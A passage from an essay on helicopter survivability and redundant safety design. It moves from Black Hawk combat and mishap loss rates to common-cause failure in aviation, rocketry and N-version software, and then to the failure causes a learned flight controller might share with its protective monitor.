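The rates by weapon are more informative than the total. Losses to small arms, the threat in the Army's requirement, almost disappeared, while losses to other weapons rose. This is the pattern to expect if the protection worked against the threat its designers had in mind and did much less against other weapons.

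However, these rates cover every type of helicopter. The Black Hawk and the Apache, both designed to the post-Vietnam requirements, flew only 60 percent of the later combat hours. Comparing the Black Hawk with older designs in the same war would be a much better test, since both would have faced the same enemy. Couch and Lindell chart the losses by type but warn against comparing types without a loss rate for each.

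Sikorsky counted more than 900,000 flight hours for the Army's Black Hawks in Iraq and Afghanistan since February 2003, according to Shephard Media's *US Army H-60 fleet nears 1 million flight hours in Iraq, Afghanistan*. The company also said they had flown those hours without a material failure, but that claim depends on what the manufacturer counts as one. Calculating a rate of shootdowns per flight hour would also require the number of these helicopters that the enemy shot down. The chart doesn't give that number because it groups the Army's Black Hawks with the Navy's and Air Force's versions.

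During the Vietnam War, the Army added armour and crashworthy fuel tanks to its helicopters, and duplicate hydraulics to cargo and utility models. The 16.26 figure averages aircraft with and without these improvements, so the gap between an unprotected helicopter and a Black Hawk may be wider than the table shows.

### Other explanations for the fall

Couch and Lindell credit aircraft design, tactics, and night flying. Helicopters in Vietnam had no night-vision equipment and flew mostly by day, when gunners could see them. In Iraq and Afghanistan, night flights were routine, but three quarters of the combat losses came in daylight or twilight.

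Night flying probably helped, but it is very unlikely to account for a sevenfold fall in the loss rate. Daylight and twilight losses came to about 1.7 for every 100,000 hours flown, day and night combined. If half of the flying was at night, the daytime rate was about 3.5, less than a quarter of Vietnam's. For the daytime rate to match Vietnam's, helicopters would have had to do almost 90 percent of their flying in the dark.

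Tactics are harder to dismiss as an explanation for limited losses. Conetta (2008), in *Rotocraft for War*, argues that changes in how crews flew, not technology, were the main way to limit losses in these wars. Helicopters began to fly in pairs about 500 metres apart so one could cover the other. They crossed dangerous areas faster and higher, avoided predictable routes, and largely stopped hovering to shoot. Commanders also marked out zones where nobody was to fly. Conetta thinks these measures limited the helicopters' usefulness, because they kept them from some of the work that armies buy them for.

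Helicopter losses also depended on the enemy. Conetta notes that US forces in Iraq lost more helicopters to enemy fire in 2006 and 2007 than in the two years before, even as the Army was fitting better missile-warning and jamming equipment. The helicopters had not become easier to destroy, so the increase must have come from how often and how well insurgents attacked them. US forces lost only three fighter and attack jets to enemy action in Iraq and Afghanistan. Couch and Lindell decline to treat this as proof of better aircraft because the threat to jets was so much lower than in Vietnam, and the same caution is reasonable for helicopters.

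Comparing losses by weapon helps narrow the explanation but does not settle it. Darkness, unpredictable routes and a less active enemy should reduce losses to every kind of weapon. Losses to rifles fell, but losses to grenades and missiles rose, so something must have affected losses to small arms differently.

Tougher helicopters are one possible explanation. Another is that the enemy had more grenades and missiles than in Vietnam, which would raise losses to those weapons and hide the benefit of better tactics. Altitude may also have played a part, because by Conetta's figures small arms lose their effect beyond about 1,000 metres, while shoulder-fired missiles remain dangerous at greater heights. But most engagements took place within 1,000 metres, and rocket-propelled grenades are most effective within 200 metres, so flying higher should have reduced grenade losses at least as much as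 rifle losses.

To separate the causes, analysts would need the number of hits. If small-arms hits per flight hour fell fivefold between the wars, then the chance that a hit was fatal fell about fourfold, and the designers deserve much of the credit. If hits fell twentyfold, the helicopters were hardly tougher. Couch and Lindell report that small arms and automatic weapons were still the most common source of hits in the later wars, but do not give the number of hits.

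### Helicopters that took hits

Accounts of particular battles avoid part of this problem because they start with aircraft that the enemy hit. In March 2003, 31 Apaches set out to attack an Iraqi division near Karbala and ran into massed fire from rooftops. Conetta reports that the fire brought down one and damaged the other 30 badly enough to make them turn back. A year earlier in Afghanistan, all seven Apaches in Operation Anaconda took significant damage. Five had to return to base, and three of those returned to combat within 24 hours.

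In the two battles, 38 Apaches took damage and the enemy brought down one. Collins and McAulay's estimate for the Huey, a 20 percent chance of loss after five hits, would predict seven or eight losses if each aircraft had taken that many. The comparison is rough because the result depends heavily on the number of hits, and the Apache had to meet stricter requirements than the Black Hawk. Still, night flying and clever routes do not easily explain why the enemy brought down so few of the aircraft it damaged.

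Conetta uses the same battles to argue that helicopters are fragile, and Karbala did make commanders reluctant to order deep attacks. Both readings can be right, because the thirty more minutes of flight that the Army required of the Black Hawk are enough to get home but not necessarily to finish the mission.

The named Black Hawk losses mostly involve heavier weapons or several hits. In Mogadishu in October 1993, rocket-propelled grenades brought down two MH-60s, a special-operations version of the Black Hawk. On 20 January 2007, a UH-60 in Iraq was trying to land after taking fire when a grenade hit it, and 12 people died. Cases like this complicate the weapon-by-weapon rates, because each loss has to be counted under one weapon even if an earlier hit had already forced the helicopter down.

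In April 2026, Iranian fire hit two HH-60W helicopters, a rescue version of the Black Hawk, as they searched for the crew of a downed F-15E. Mediaite's *Rescue Helicopters Hit by Iranian Fire During Daring Mission to Find Downed Pilot* cites a US official saying everyone aboard was safe. Both helicopters left Iranian airspace, according to a Reuters report that RTÉ relayed. Whether they survived because of redundancy depends on what hit them and where.

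Two months later an Iranian drone brought down an Army Apache, and rescuers recovered the crew (Noury, 2026, *‘They got very lucky,’ Trump says of downed Apache helicopter’s crew*). The Army had no reason to include cheap drones in the list of threats it wrote in the early 1970s.

### Losses without enemy fire

Mishaps, the military's term for accidents, caused 305 of the 375 helicopter losses that Couch and Lindell counted worldwide between October 2001 and September 2009. Even in combat zones, the loss rate from mishaps was more than twice the rate from enemy action, at 5.19 per 100,000 flight hours compared with 2.31. Outside combat zones, the mishap rate was 1.81, still above the Pentagon's goal of 0.5.

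The study attributes 78 percent of the mishap losses to human factors. In the combat zones, landing or taking off in blinding dust was the largest single cause, accounting for 38 of 157 losses. Another 15 occurred when pilots flew working helicopters into the ground. Couch and Lindell stress that many of these pilots had enough training but did not know where they were in relation to the ground or obstacles.

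The percentage of mishaps attributed to human factors depends on the study's counting rule, which assigns each mishap to the first event in the chain. An engine failure followed by a bad landing therefore counts as an engine failure. Successful redundancy also raises the human percentage by preventing mechanical losses, even if pilots fly no worse than before.

The Joint Aircraft Survivability Program Office's magazine attributes 60 helicopter losses to engine failures, fires, broken drive trains and other mechanical trouble. Over the 11.2 million hours flown, that is about 0.54 losses per 100,000 hours, so mechanical failures alone were enough to miss the Pentagon's goal. These figures include single-engine helicopters.

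*In Wake of Fatal Black Hawk Crash, Renewed Scrutiny of the Helicopter's Safety Record* (2023) gives later figures for the Black Hawk alone, from internal Army data that Military.com obtained. From 2012 to 2022, the Army had one serious Black Hawk mishap, usually a fatal one, per 100,000 flight hours. The Apache's rate was 1.93, although the Army had asked for more protection against gunfire on the Apache. This suggests that toughness under fire is a poor guide to how often an aircraft crashes in ordinary use. It doesn't show that the Apache is a worse design, because the two aircraft fly different missions.

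The Black Hawk's early record suggests the same. The helicopter entered service in 1979 with its redundant systems in place. Crashes killed 22 people from 1981 to 1984, and then six more crashes killed 15 people in four months. The Army grounded the whole fleet in 1985.

Most deaths in downed helicopters result from the crash. Of the 145 deaths from enemy action in Iraq and Afghanistan, weapons directly caused 12, and Couch and Lindell conclude that the other 133 most likely resulted from the effects of the crash. Deaths per combat loss on cargo and utility helicopters rose from 1.85 in Vietnam to 3.20 in Iraq and Afghanistan. They attribute this to heavier weapons, which kill more people per aircraft and caused a larger share of the losses once small arms had become less dangerous. In many of the low-speed accidents, the airframe held together, and the people who died in the cabin had no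 restraint or only a gunner's belt. The Pentagon had last updated its crashworthiness standards in the 1970s.

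## Checking that two layers do not fail together

Suppose a learned controller gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 demands (occasions on which it has to work), and its protective layer fails to stop one such command in 1,000. The two layers would then fail together once in a million demands, as would two independent hydraulic systems with the same failure rates.

Nuclear engineers introduced the *beta-factor model* in the 1970s to allow for shared causes. It divides each layer's failures into a fraction β that disables both layers at once and a remainder that is independent. If each layer fails with probability *p*, the probability that both fail is

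β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

If each layer fails on one in 1,000 demands (*p*) and 5 percent of those failures have causes that disable both layers (β), shared causes produce 50 double failures per million demands. Independent failures that happen to coincide add 0.9. The total is about 51 per million, compared with one per million if all failures were independent.

| Share of failures in common (β) | Double failures per million demands | Portion due to shared causes |
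|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | None |
| 0.1% | 2 | 50% |
| 1% | 11 | 91% |
| 5% | 51 | 98% |
| 10% | 101 | 99% |

Shared causes account for half of the double failures even when β is only 0.1 percent. Above that level, making the layers more reliable or adding another layer helps much less than it seems to. If β stays at 5 percent, making each layer ten times more reliable reduces double failures tenfold, not a hundredfold. A third layer with the same shared causes would remove almost all of the 0.9 double failures that come from independent faults, but none of the 50 that come from shared causes. Cutting β to 1 percent reduces the total from 51 to 11, even if neither layer becomes more reliable on its own.

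The model assumes two similar layers, but a neural network and a simple monitor are very different. To find the probability that two unlike layers both fail, engineers have to multiply the probability that the controller fails by the probability that the layer fails *when the controller has failed*. Suppose the controller makes most of its mistakes in fog, and the layer measures height with a laser, which fog scatters. A team could fly the layer a thousand times in all kinds of weather, see one failure, and still not know how often it works when the controller fails.

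### How aviation looks for shared causes

Aircraft manufacturers, like vulnerability analysts, begin with fault trees. Where several things must fail together, the analyst joins them with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities. This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, so someone has to check that they are.

The current procedure is in SAE International's *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), or ARP4761A, which replaced a 1996 edition. Engineers use three analyses to look for shared causes:

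- *Zonal safety analysis* goes through the aircraft one compartment at a time. Engineers check what shares the space and what a leak, a fire or a loose part could reach.
- *Particular risk analysis* takes one event at a time, such as a burst tyre, a bird strike or a disintegrating engine, and traces everything it could damage, in any compartment. The Black Hawk's single-bullet requirement called for much the same exercise.
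- *Common mode analysis* looks for causes that distance cannot stop, such as a faulty chip design in both computers or a wrong requirement behind both programs.

Design mistakes are the hardest of these causes to assess, and regulators disagreed about how much protection to demand. Experts from the Brazilian, European, US and Canadian authorities met from 2022 to 2025 to agree on a method. The Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft* describes the resulting method, which has four main steps.

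1. List the catastrophic failures, including those in which a system does the wrong thing as well as those in which it stops.
2. Draw an "error tree" for each one, with mistakes in requirements, design or implementation in place of broken parts.
3. Find every mistake, or combination of mistakes, that would be enough to cause the catastrophe. For each combination, ask whether a single mistake could produce all of it.
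4. Identify what would contain the effects. Add protection where it is feasible, and justify whatever exposure remains.

The error trees contain no probabilities, so a manufacturer cannot assign a design mistake a 5 percent chance and multiply that through the tree. The regulators acknowledge that the assessment is subjective, so they want to see it early, while the design is still easy to change.

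The regulators illustrate the method with an imaginary flap controller that has a command computer and a monitoring computer. Both use the same type of input-output chip, so one design error could corrupt the flap position in both. The regulators accept the shared chip type because the software attaches a check code to the data, which lets the flight control system detect the corruption and use a safe default value.

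They reject another part of the design, in which the monitoring computer's processor both helps to release the flap brakes and runs the monitor that should notice when the flaps don't respond. One processor error could stop the flaps and keep the monitor from alerting the crew, though the tree shows these as two separate failures.

The analyst also has to choose the right level of detail for the tree. A single box for "flight computer" hides anything the control program and its monitor share. If every filter and limiter has its own box, each will look too simple to be wrong, although many errors arise from how they interact.

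### One engine and three hydraulic systems

On 19 July 1989, a United Airlines DC-10 with 296 people aboard was cruising at 37,000 feet when the fan disk of its tail engine broke apart. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990), the designers had taken care to separate the aircraft's three hydraulic systems, any one of which could keep it flying. Each had its own fluid and drew power from a different engine. Motors could pass power from one system to another without mixing the fluids, so a leak could not spread as it can through the Black Hawk's backup pump.

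The pipes also took different routes. No. 1 ran along the left side of the fuselage and No. 3 along the right. No. 2 stayed behind the wing, out of reach of fragments from the wing engines. In the tail, the designers ended the No. 3 pipes early to reduce their exposure to the tail engine.

When the disk broke, fragments cut hydraulic systems No. 1 and No. 3 in the right half of the tailplane. The No. 2 system's pumps were mounted on the failed engine, and the breakup tore away parts of that system. Within about a minute, the control surfaces had stopped moving. The crew steered with the throttles of the two remaining engines for more than 40 minutes and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft broke up on landing. The crash killed 111 people, and another passenger died a month later.

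The three systems came together in the tail because each moved control surfaces there. Redundant systems often lose their separation at the point where they act.

In July 1970 the manufacturer, Douglas, told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the chance of one engine's failure endangering other systems was "extremely remote". The FAA accepted this 16 days later. It did not publish a method for working out where engine fragments might go until 1988. The NTSB found that even this method might underestimate how widely large pieces could spread.

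The NTSB also reviewed earlier accidents. In 1981, the fan came off the tail engine of a Lockheed L-1011 and disabled three of the plane's four hydraulic systems, and the crew landed using the fourth. In 1985, a badly repaired bulkhead gave way on a Boeing 747 in Japan and disabled all four hydraulic systems, and more than 500 people died. The NTSB saw no inherent safety advantage in adding more hydraulic systems. It wanted backups that used a different source of power, which supports adding different kinds of backup rather than more copies of the same one.

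Douglas's remedy was a valve that closes off the No. 3 hydraulic system's pipes to the tail when that system's fluid runs low. The crew would then keep slow control of pitch and some control of roll. The valve adds a smaller risk, because a leak elsewhere in the No. 3 system can make it cut off that system's supply to an undamaged tail.

The inspections were also redundant only in appearance. Mechanics checked the disk for cracks six times, always with the same fluorescent dye method. The NTSB concluded that at the last check, 760 flights before the accident, the crack was almost half an inch long and detectable. The crack was in the disk's central hole. During inspection the disk hung from a cable that ran through this hole, and the cable may have hidden the crack. More inspections would have added little if they missed the crack for the same reason.

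### The gearbox that could not run dry

The US rule on gearboxes for large helicopters also used the phrase "extremely remote". Manufacturers had to show by test that a helicopter could keep flying for 30 minutes after losing its gearbox oil, unless such a loss was extremely remote. The Black Hawk's gearbox can run dry for that long. In a 2002 test, Sikorsky drained the main gearbox of the S-92, a larger civil helicopter it developed later, and the gearbox failed after about 11 minutes.

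The FAA certified the S-92 even though its gearbox had not run dry for 30 minutes. Sikorsky treated the oil cooler and its pipes as the likely source of a total leak and added a valve to bypass them, instead of redesigning the gearbox to run dry. For all other leaks, it relied on the rule's exception, and the FAA agreed.

On 12 March 2009, Cougar Helicopters Flight 91 was taking workers to oil platforms off Newfoundland when titanium studs holding the gearbox's oil filter bowl broke. The bypass valve could not help, because the oil was escaping at the filter. Canada's Transportation Safety Board found that the tail rotor lost its drive about 11 minutes after the oil pressure dropped. The helicopter hit the sea, and 17 of the 18 people aboard died. The same kind of stud had failed on another S-92 in Australia eight months earlier.

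The pilots had gauges for oil pressure and oil temperature, and expected a real loss of oil to make the temperature rise. But the temperature sensor needed oil around it to give a meaningful reading. The leak lowered the pressure while the temperature reading still looked normal, so the pilots concluded that they probably had a faulty pump or sensor. A monitor that compares two signals can fail in the same way if one event affects both.

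When analysts call an event extremely remote, they remove its branch from the fault tree. Anyone reviewing that claim needs the list of causes it covers, because an estimate for leaks from the cooler does not include failure of a filter stud.

### Two computers with the same program

Redundant hardware works well against wear because parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions against immediately concluding the same about software. A program doesn't wear out, and two copies given the same input make the same mistake.

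The European rocket Ariane 5 had two identical units that measured its motion, one active and one on standby. On 4 June 1996, during the rocket's first flight (Ariane 501), both shut down about 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began. An inquiry board led by Jacques-Louis Lions published the explanation that July.

The software came from Ariane 4. One instruction converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 4 never produced a value too large to convert at this stage of flight, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster. The conversion failed in the standby unit, then in the active unit less than a tenth of a second later. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke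 up.

The calculation had no use after lift-off. Programmers had protected four of seven similar conversions against numbers that were too large and left the other three unprotected to save computing time.

According to the inquiry board, the designers were thinking about random hardware failures. If a unit has a broken chip, it makes sense to shut it down and switch to the spare. But if the fault is in the program that both units run, the same response shuts down both units. Running a learned controller on two computers likewise protects against a broken computer but not against a bad command from the controller.

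### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers can instead have separate teams write different programs for the same task and use the majority output. This is called *N-version programming*, and its appeal depends on the programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of that assumption.

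Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

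The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed on about 126 of the same inputs, but this happened on 1,255. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give wrong results when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot the case in which they form an angle of 180 degrees. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on every input on which the second failed.

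About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, testing would lower *p* but raise β, and a team that multiplied the lower failure rates together would become more overconfident as it tested.

The experiment has limits. The programmers were students, the longest program had 1,004 lines, and there was only one task. Knight and Leveson respond that many of the students had worked as programmers, and that the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs. They also think a project would probably duplicate only its small, critical functions. They do not claim the result applies to every program. Supporters of N-version programming objected to the study, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A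 Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

In a later paper, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) helped to explain the result. They found that programmers had often made equivalent mistakes in the difficult parts of the problem. In other cases the mistakes looked unrelated but still caused failures on the same unusual inputs.

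### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a mathematical model of this in 1985. Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write for a task. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the fraction of those programs that fail on it. An easy input has a θ near zero, and a hard one has a larger θ. A program chosen at random fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ over the inputs that occur in use. Two programs chosen separately both fail with probability

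E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product of the two programs' failure probabilities. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies from one input to another. A variance cannot be negative, so the probability that separately written programs fail together is at least that product, and equals it only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 99 percent of inputs are so easy that no program fails on them, and one program in ten fails on each of the rest. The average failure rate is one in 1,000, so multiplying the rates for two programs gives one double failure in a million. But hard inputs come up once in a hundred, and both programs fail on one in a hundred of those, so the true figure is 100 in a million.

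The teams in this model never influence each other. Still, if one program fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too, because the input was probably a hard one.

In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that work in deliberately different ways. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the probability that both programs fail is

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

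The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the example, suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard for each method. If these are the same inputs, double failures remain at 100 in a million. If half of them are the same, double failures fall to 50 in a million. If none are the same, the two programs never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently.

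This gives some support to the idea of a protective layer, because a monitor that checks height has a different and much simpler job than the network that flies the aircraft, so it may tend to fail on different inputs. But the covariance between their failures isn't necessarily small just because only one of them is a neural network. Both may be less reliable in fog or near the edge of the aircraft's performance.

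### What diversity is still worth

Knight and Leveson's counts also show that diversity helped. Each program failed an average of 702 times in a million tests. Two programs picked at random would both fail about 13 times in a million, so adding the second program reduced failures by a factor of 54. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been about 1,900. A majority vote among three programs would fail about 37 times in a million, a reduction by a factor of 19 compared with one program.

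The pair does better than the trio because the figure of 13 counts only inputs on which both programs fail. When just one fails, the two disagree, but the disagreement doesn't show which is right, so the system needs a safe fallback. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that had one. The Airbus A310's slats and flaps had two different programs, and a lasting disagreement disconnected the system, which the aircraft could fly and land without. On Swedish railways, disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its protective layer needs a working backup controller.

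Measuring the benefit of a second layer becomes impractical at the reliability aviation requires. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failure at very low failure rates. Showing with 95 percent confidence that two layers fail together no more than once in a million demands would already take about three million demands without a double failure.

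Regulators still rely on diversity, but they want designers to have a reason for each difference. The Certification Management Team notes that using two compilers protects against compiler errors but not against a wrong requirement, which both programs will implement. It recommends giving the backup different, simpler behaviour and fewer sensors, and placing monitors at a high level, where they can catch the effects of many kinds of mistakes. It doesn't accept extra testing as a substitute, and it gives little credit for pilot intervention, because pilots may not have time to recognize and correct an unforeseen error.

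EUROCAE (2025), the European standards body for aviation electronics, announced guidance on common mode analysis for the lift and thrust systems of electric vertical-takeoff aircraft.

Nuclear engineers have reached a similar position. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a company's account of its own control software, cites work by Liu and Ma on digital controls in nuclear plants. Operating experience in those plants suggests that software faults in identical copies are the main common-cause concern, and that design diversity is the established defence. This is evidence of the industry's concerns and practice, but it does not measure how much diversity helps.

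Language models have also made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with this. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, ten versions from one model are ten draws from a narrow population. If the model consistently misreads a specification, all ten may contain the error. Versions from different models might differ more, but models trained on much of the same public code may make some of the same mistakes.

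### What a learned controller and its layer may share

Engineers look for shared causes of failure by drawing one diagram for the controller and one for the safety layer. They trace every input to its physical source, and every design decision to the document, data or person it came from. Anything that appears on both diagrams needs a test or an argument to show that it won't make both fail together. The most revealing test is usually to make the shared item fail on purpose and see whether the safety layer still intervenes.

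The unmanned aircraft that must stay above 100 metres might have a separate altimeter for its monitor. If both altimeters share a power supply, its failure can remove both readings. If a technician calibrates both with the same faulty instrument, both can read 60 metres too high, even if they have separate wiring and work on different principles.

A link that disables both sides once in 10,000 demands adds 100 double failures per million demands, so it deserves attention before one that does so once in ten million. Removing a link can create a new one. If engineers add a comparison unit to decide which of two sensors to trust, both sides may come to depend on that unit. Engineers therefore have to analyze each remedy too, and repeat the analysis when they retrain the controller or change the safety layer.

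| What they may share | How to find the link | How to cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Trace each reading to its instrument, including the mounting, wiring and any air inlet or antenna. Inject a believable false reading and see whether the monitor notices. | Give the layer its own sensor, preferably one that works on a different principle. |
| State estimate (computed height, speed and attitude) | List every quantity that the layer takes from the controller's software. Add a slow drift to each one in simulation. | Calculate the layer's values from raw measurements by a simpler method, and widen the safety margin to allow for the lower accuracy. Learned perception needs separate treatment. |
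| Computer | List the processors, operating systems, libraries and compilers on both sides. Crash or overload the controller's computer while the layer has to act. | Run the layer on a separate processor of a different design, with as little common software as possible. |
| Power | Follow both supplies back to the battery or generator. Disconnect and short-circuit each supply in turn on the ground. | Give the layer a separate supply that can last for the whole recovery, including the power the actuators need. |
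| Timing | Look for common clocks, data buses and schedulers. Delay, freeze and repeat messages. | Give the layer its own clock, and have it treat late or repeated data as a fault. |
| Simulator | List the models and constants used both to train the controller and to tune the monitor. Compare them with flight measurements, especially the backup's delay and upward acceleration. | Set the monitor's limits from flight data or from a model that a different team built, with a margin for the remaining error. |
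| Requirements | Trace both specifications back to their common sources. Ask people who wrote neither to list the hazards, and look for any that both specifications omit. | Derive the layer's requirements directly from the hazards, not from the controller's specification. |
| People | Compare the designers, reviewers, suppliers and maintenance staff on both sides. Look for anyone whose single mistake could affect both. | Use separate teams and reviewers. Have different technicians service the two sides, with different calibration equipment. |

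## Accidents in which no part had to break

Some accidents happen while the equipment works as its designers intended, so an aircraft can be lost even if engineers remove every shared link between the controller and its protective layer. The Black Hawk has had accidents of this kind and others similar to them. Its longest-running problem involves the tail, where electronics move a large surface through its full range without pilot input.

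### The stabilator

The Black Hawk's horizontal tail surface, the *stabilator*, pivots as a whole. In a hover, the main rotor blows air down on it, which would push the tail down and the nose up. To avoid this, the stabilator tilts its trailing edge down by as much as 39 degrees to line up with the flow. At higher speed the same angle would lift the tail and force the nose down, so the stabilator has to flatten as the helicopter accelerates.

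The U.S. Army manual lists four inputs:

- Airspeed, which sets the basic angle.
- The position of the collective, the lever that controls the rotor's lift. The stabilator moves to cancel the pitching that a change of lift would cause.
- The rate at which the nose is rising or falling, which lets the stabilator damp the effect of gusts.
- Sideways acceleration, which shows that the helicopter is slipping sideways and that the airflow over the tail has changed.

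Two amplifiers process these inputs, and two electric actuators move the stabilator. If one actuator fails, the other can still move the stabilator through roughly two thirds of its range. A fault monitor compares the actuators' positions and switches off the automatic mode if they differ too much. The stabilator then normally stops where it is, warning lights come on, and a beeping tone sounds. The pilots take over with a switch and have to set the stabilator flat above 40 knots and fully down below 40.

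Comparing the stabilator's two actuators reveals only disagreement between them, so it cannot catch an error that moves both together. The UH-60 manual forbids automatic mode above 70 knots once one airspeed sensor has failed, because losing the other would drive the stabilator fully down. It also mentions a remote possibility of a malfunction with no warning.

Pressing the reset button to restore the automatic mode turns it on for a second before the monitor can shut it off again. If one actuator is receiving a false full-travel signal, the surface can move four or five degrees in that second, and repeated attempts can take it to an unsafe position.

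### A false airspeed on take-off

Early Black Hawks tended to drop their noses during take-off, usually between 50 and 70 knots. *Preliminary Airworthiness Evaluation of UH-60A with an Improved Airspeed System* (Hanks, MacMullin and Skinner, 1983) describes the cause and the Army's attempt to correct it. The probes that measure airspeed were above the cockpit, where the main rotor's wake probably swept across them as the helicopter accelerated. The indicated speed briefly fell by about 15 knots while the real speed was still rising. The stabilator lowered its trailing edge about five degrees, as it should when the helicopter slows down, and the nose dropped. Pilots had to pull the stick back about an inch to hold their attitude. At heavy weights this happened close to the ground, often with no spare power.

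No part had broken. The probes measured the air that reached them, and the electronics followed their schedule. A third probe in the same wake would not have helped much.

Sikorsky and the Army made 64 test flights between October 1982 and April 1983. They tilted the probes, reduced the stabilator's response to the collective at high power, and smoothed the airspeed signal before it reached the stabilator. The smoothing had a time constant of 3 seconds, compared with 0.4 in the production aircraft.

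Smoothing also makes the filtered speed lag behind real changes. In a simple model of such a filter with time constant *τ*, a fraction 1 − *e*^(−*d*/*τ*) of a false drop in speed lasting *d* seconds gets through. If the real speed rises steadily by *r* knots per second, the filtered speed ends up *rτ* knots behind. The table uses a one-second drop and an acceleration of 5 knots per second, both chosen for illustration.

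| | 0.4-second time constant | 3-second time constant |
|---|---|---|
| How much of a false 15-knot drop gets through | 13.8 knots | 4.3 knots |
| Lag during a real acceleration | 2 knots | 15 knots |

The lag is in the dangerous direction, because it leaves the stabilator further down than it should be at the helicopter's true speed. In the flight tests, rapid acceleration from low speed took the stabilator up to two degrees past its published limits. Hanks and colleagues noticed no bad effect on handling but wanted a caution in the manual. The Army's engineering directorate refused because it considered the excess minor and thought the caution would make crews needlessly careful.

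The changes roughly halved the nose drop. The pilots' rating of a slow take-off improved from 7 to 5 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). A probe on the nose, less exposed to the rotor's wake, almost eliminated the problem, but the test programme ended before the engineers could develop it fully. The directorate recommended the version that needed the fewest modifications to the aircraft.

### Radio waves: the allegation and the evidence

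In November 1987 the Knight-Ridder newspapers alleged that ordinary radio transmissions could generate false commands in the Black Hawk's electronics, and that the resulting crashes might have killed at least 22 servicemen. An unnamed senior Army aviator said that interference was flipping helicopters upside down. Army spokesman Major Phil Soucy replied that intensive tests related to five crashes had not linked interference to any deaths, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ordinary Radio Waves Allegedly Can Knock Down Combat Copter*. He called the helicopters "susceptible" but "not vulnerable", meaning that radio waves could affect them but would not bring them down.

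Soucy repeated the denial in March 1988. He told reporters that the worst effect in Army tests was a stabilator movement of four or five degrees, which a reasonably trained crew could easily correct. But the false airspeed readings had moved the stabilator about as far, and Army test pilots had classed the resulting nose drop as a deficiency. Whether a crew can correct such a movement depends on how high the helicopter is flying and how quickly they notice it.

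One crash near Fort Rucker, Alabama, killed three soldiers in March 1986, and Soucy acknowledged to UPI that the Army had never found the cause. Interference could have caused the crash, but the lack of an explanation is not evidence that it did.

Military Periscope's *UH-60 Black Hawk multirole helicopter* describes heavy shielding as an interim measure against interference, followed in August 1989 by a $46.5 million Army contract to make the helicopter tolerate fields of 200 volts per metre. It also describes at least one case in which interference near a German broadcasting tower made the stabilator pitch a helicopter down. This is a secondary account, and it differs from the Army's manual on which device commands the stabilator. It lists the hydraulic logic module, whereas the manual lists the two amplifiers.

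The shielding shows that the Army considered interference worth preventing, but it isn't evidence that interference caused any of the fatal crashes, and the Army never found that it did. The admitted effect is still reason enough for a designer to worry, because a strong radio field can reach both channels of a duplicated system at once.

### The Sinai crash of 2020

On 12 November 2020 a Black Hawk serving with an international peacekeeping force crashed on the island of Tiran, between the Sinai and Saudi Arabia. Seven of the eight people aboard died. Army Times obtained the investigation documents, which show that the automatic stabilator control had failed several times during the two-hour flight. The crew were controlling the stabilator manually.

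The crew had just set down a load of water from a high hover, where the stabilator should be down. The helicopter then accelerated down the mountainside with the stabilator still down. Its nose pitched down and it hit level ground at 79 knots. According to the manual, pilots will lose pitch control if they keep accelerating with the stabilator in this position.

In this case equipment did malfunction, but the malfunction alone did not make the helicopter uncontrollable. By then the automatic mode was off, and the pilots could move the stabilator with a switch. The danger was that its safe position depended on speed. A stabilator that stops in place is in a reasonable position at first, but becomes dangerous when the helicopter changes speed. The crew then has to remember to adjust it each time they pass 40 knots, which the electronics normally do, on top of their other work.

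The Army attributed the crash to human error, as it did every serious Black Hawk mishap of the preceding three years. The field report made no recommendations. In run-time assurance terms, the monitor had passed control to a backup that consisted of two busy people and a rule. The finding of human error identifies the last thing that went wrong, but does not establish whether that backup was good enough.

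### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army UH-60L was flying south along the Potomac River while its pilot took an annual test with night-vision goggles. A regional airliner, PSA Airlines Flight 5342, was circling to land on runway 33 at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet, killing all 67 people aboard.

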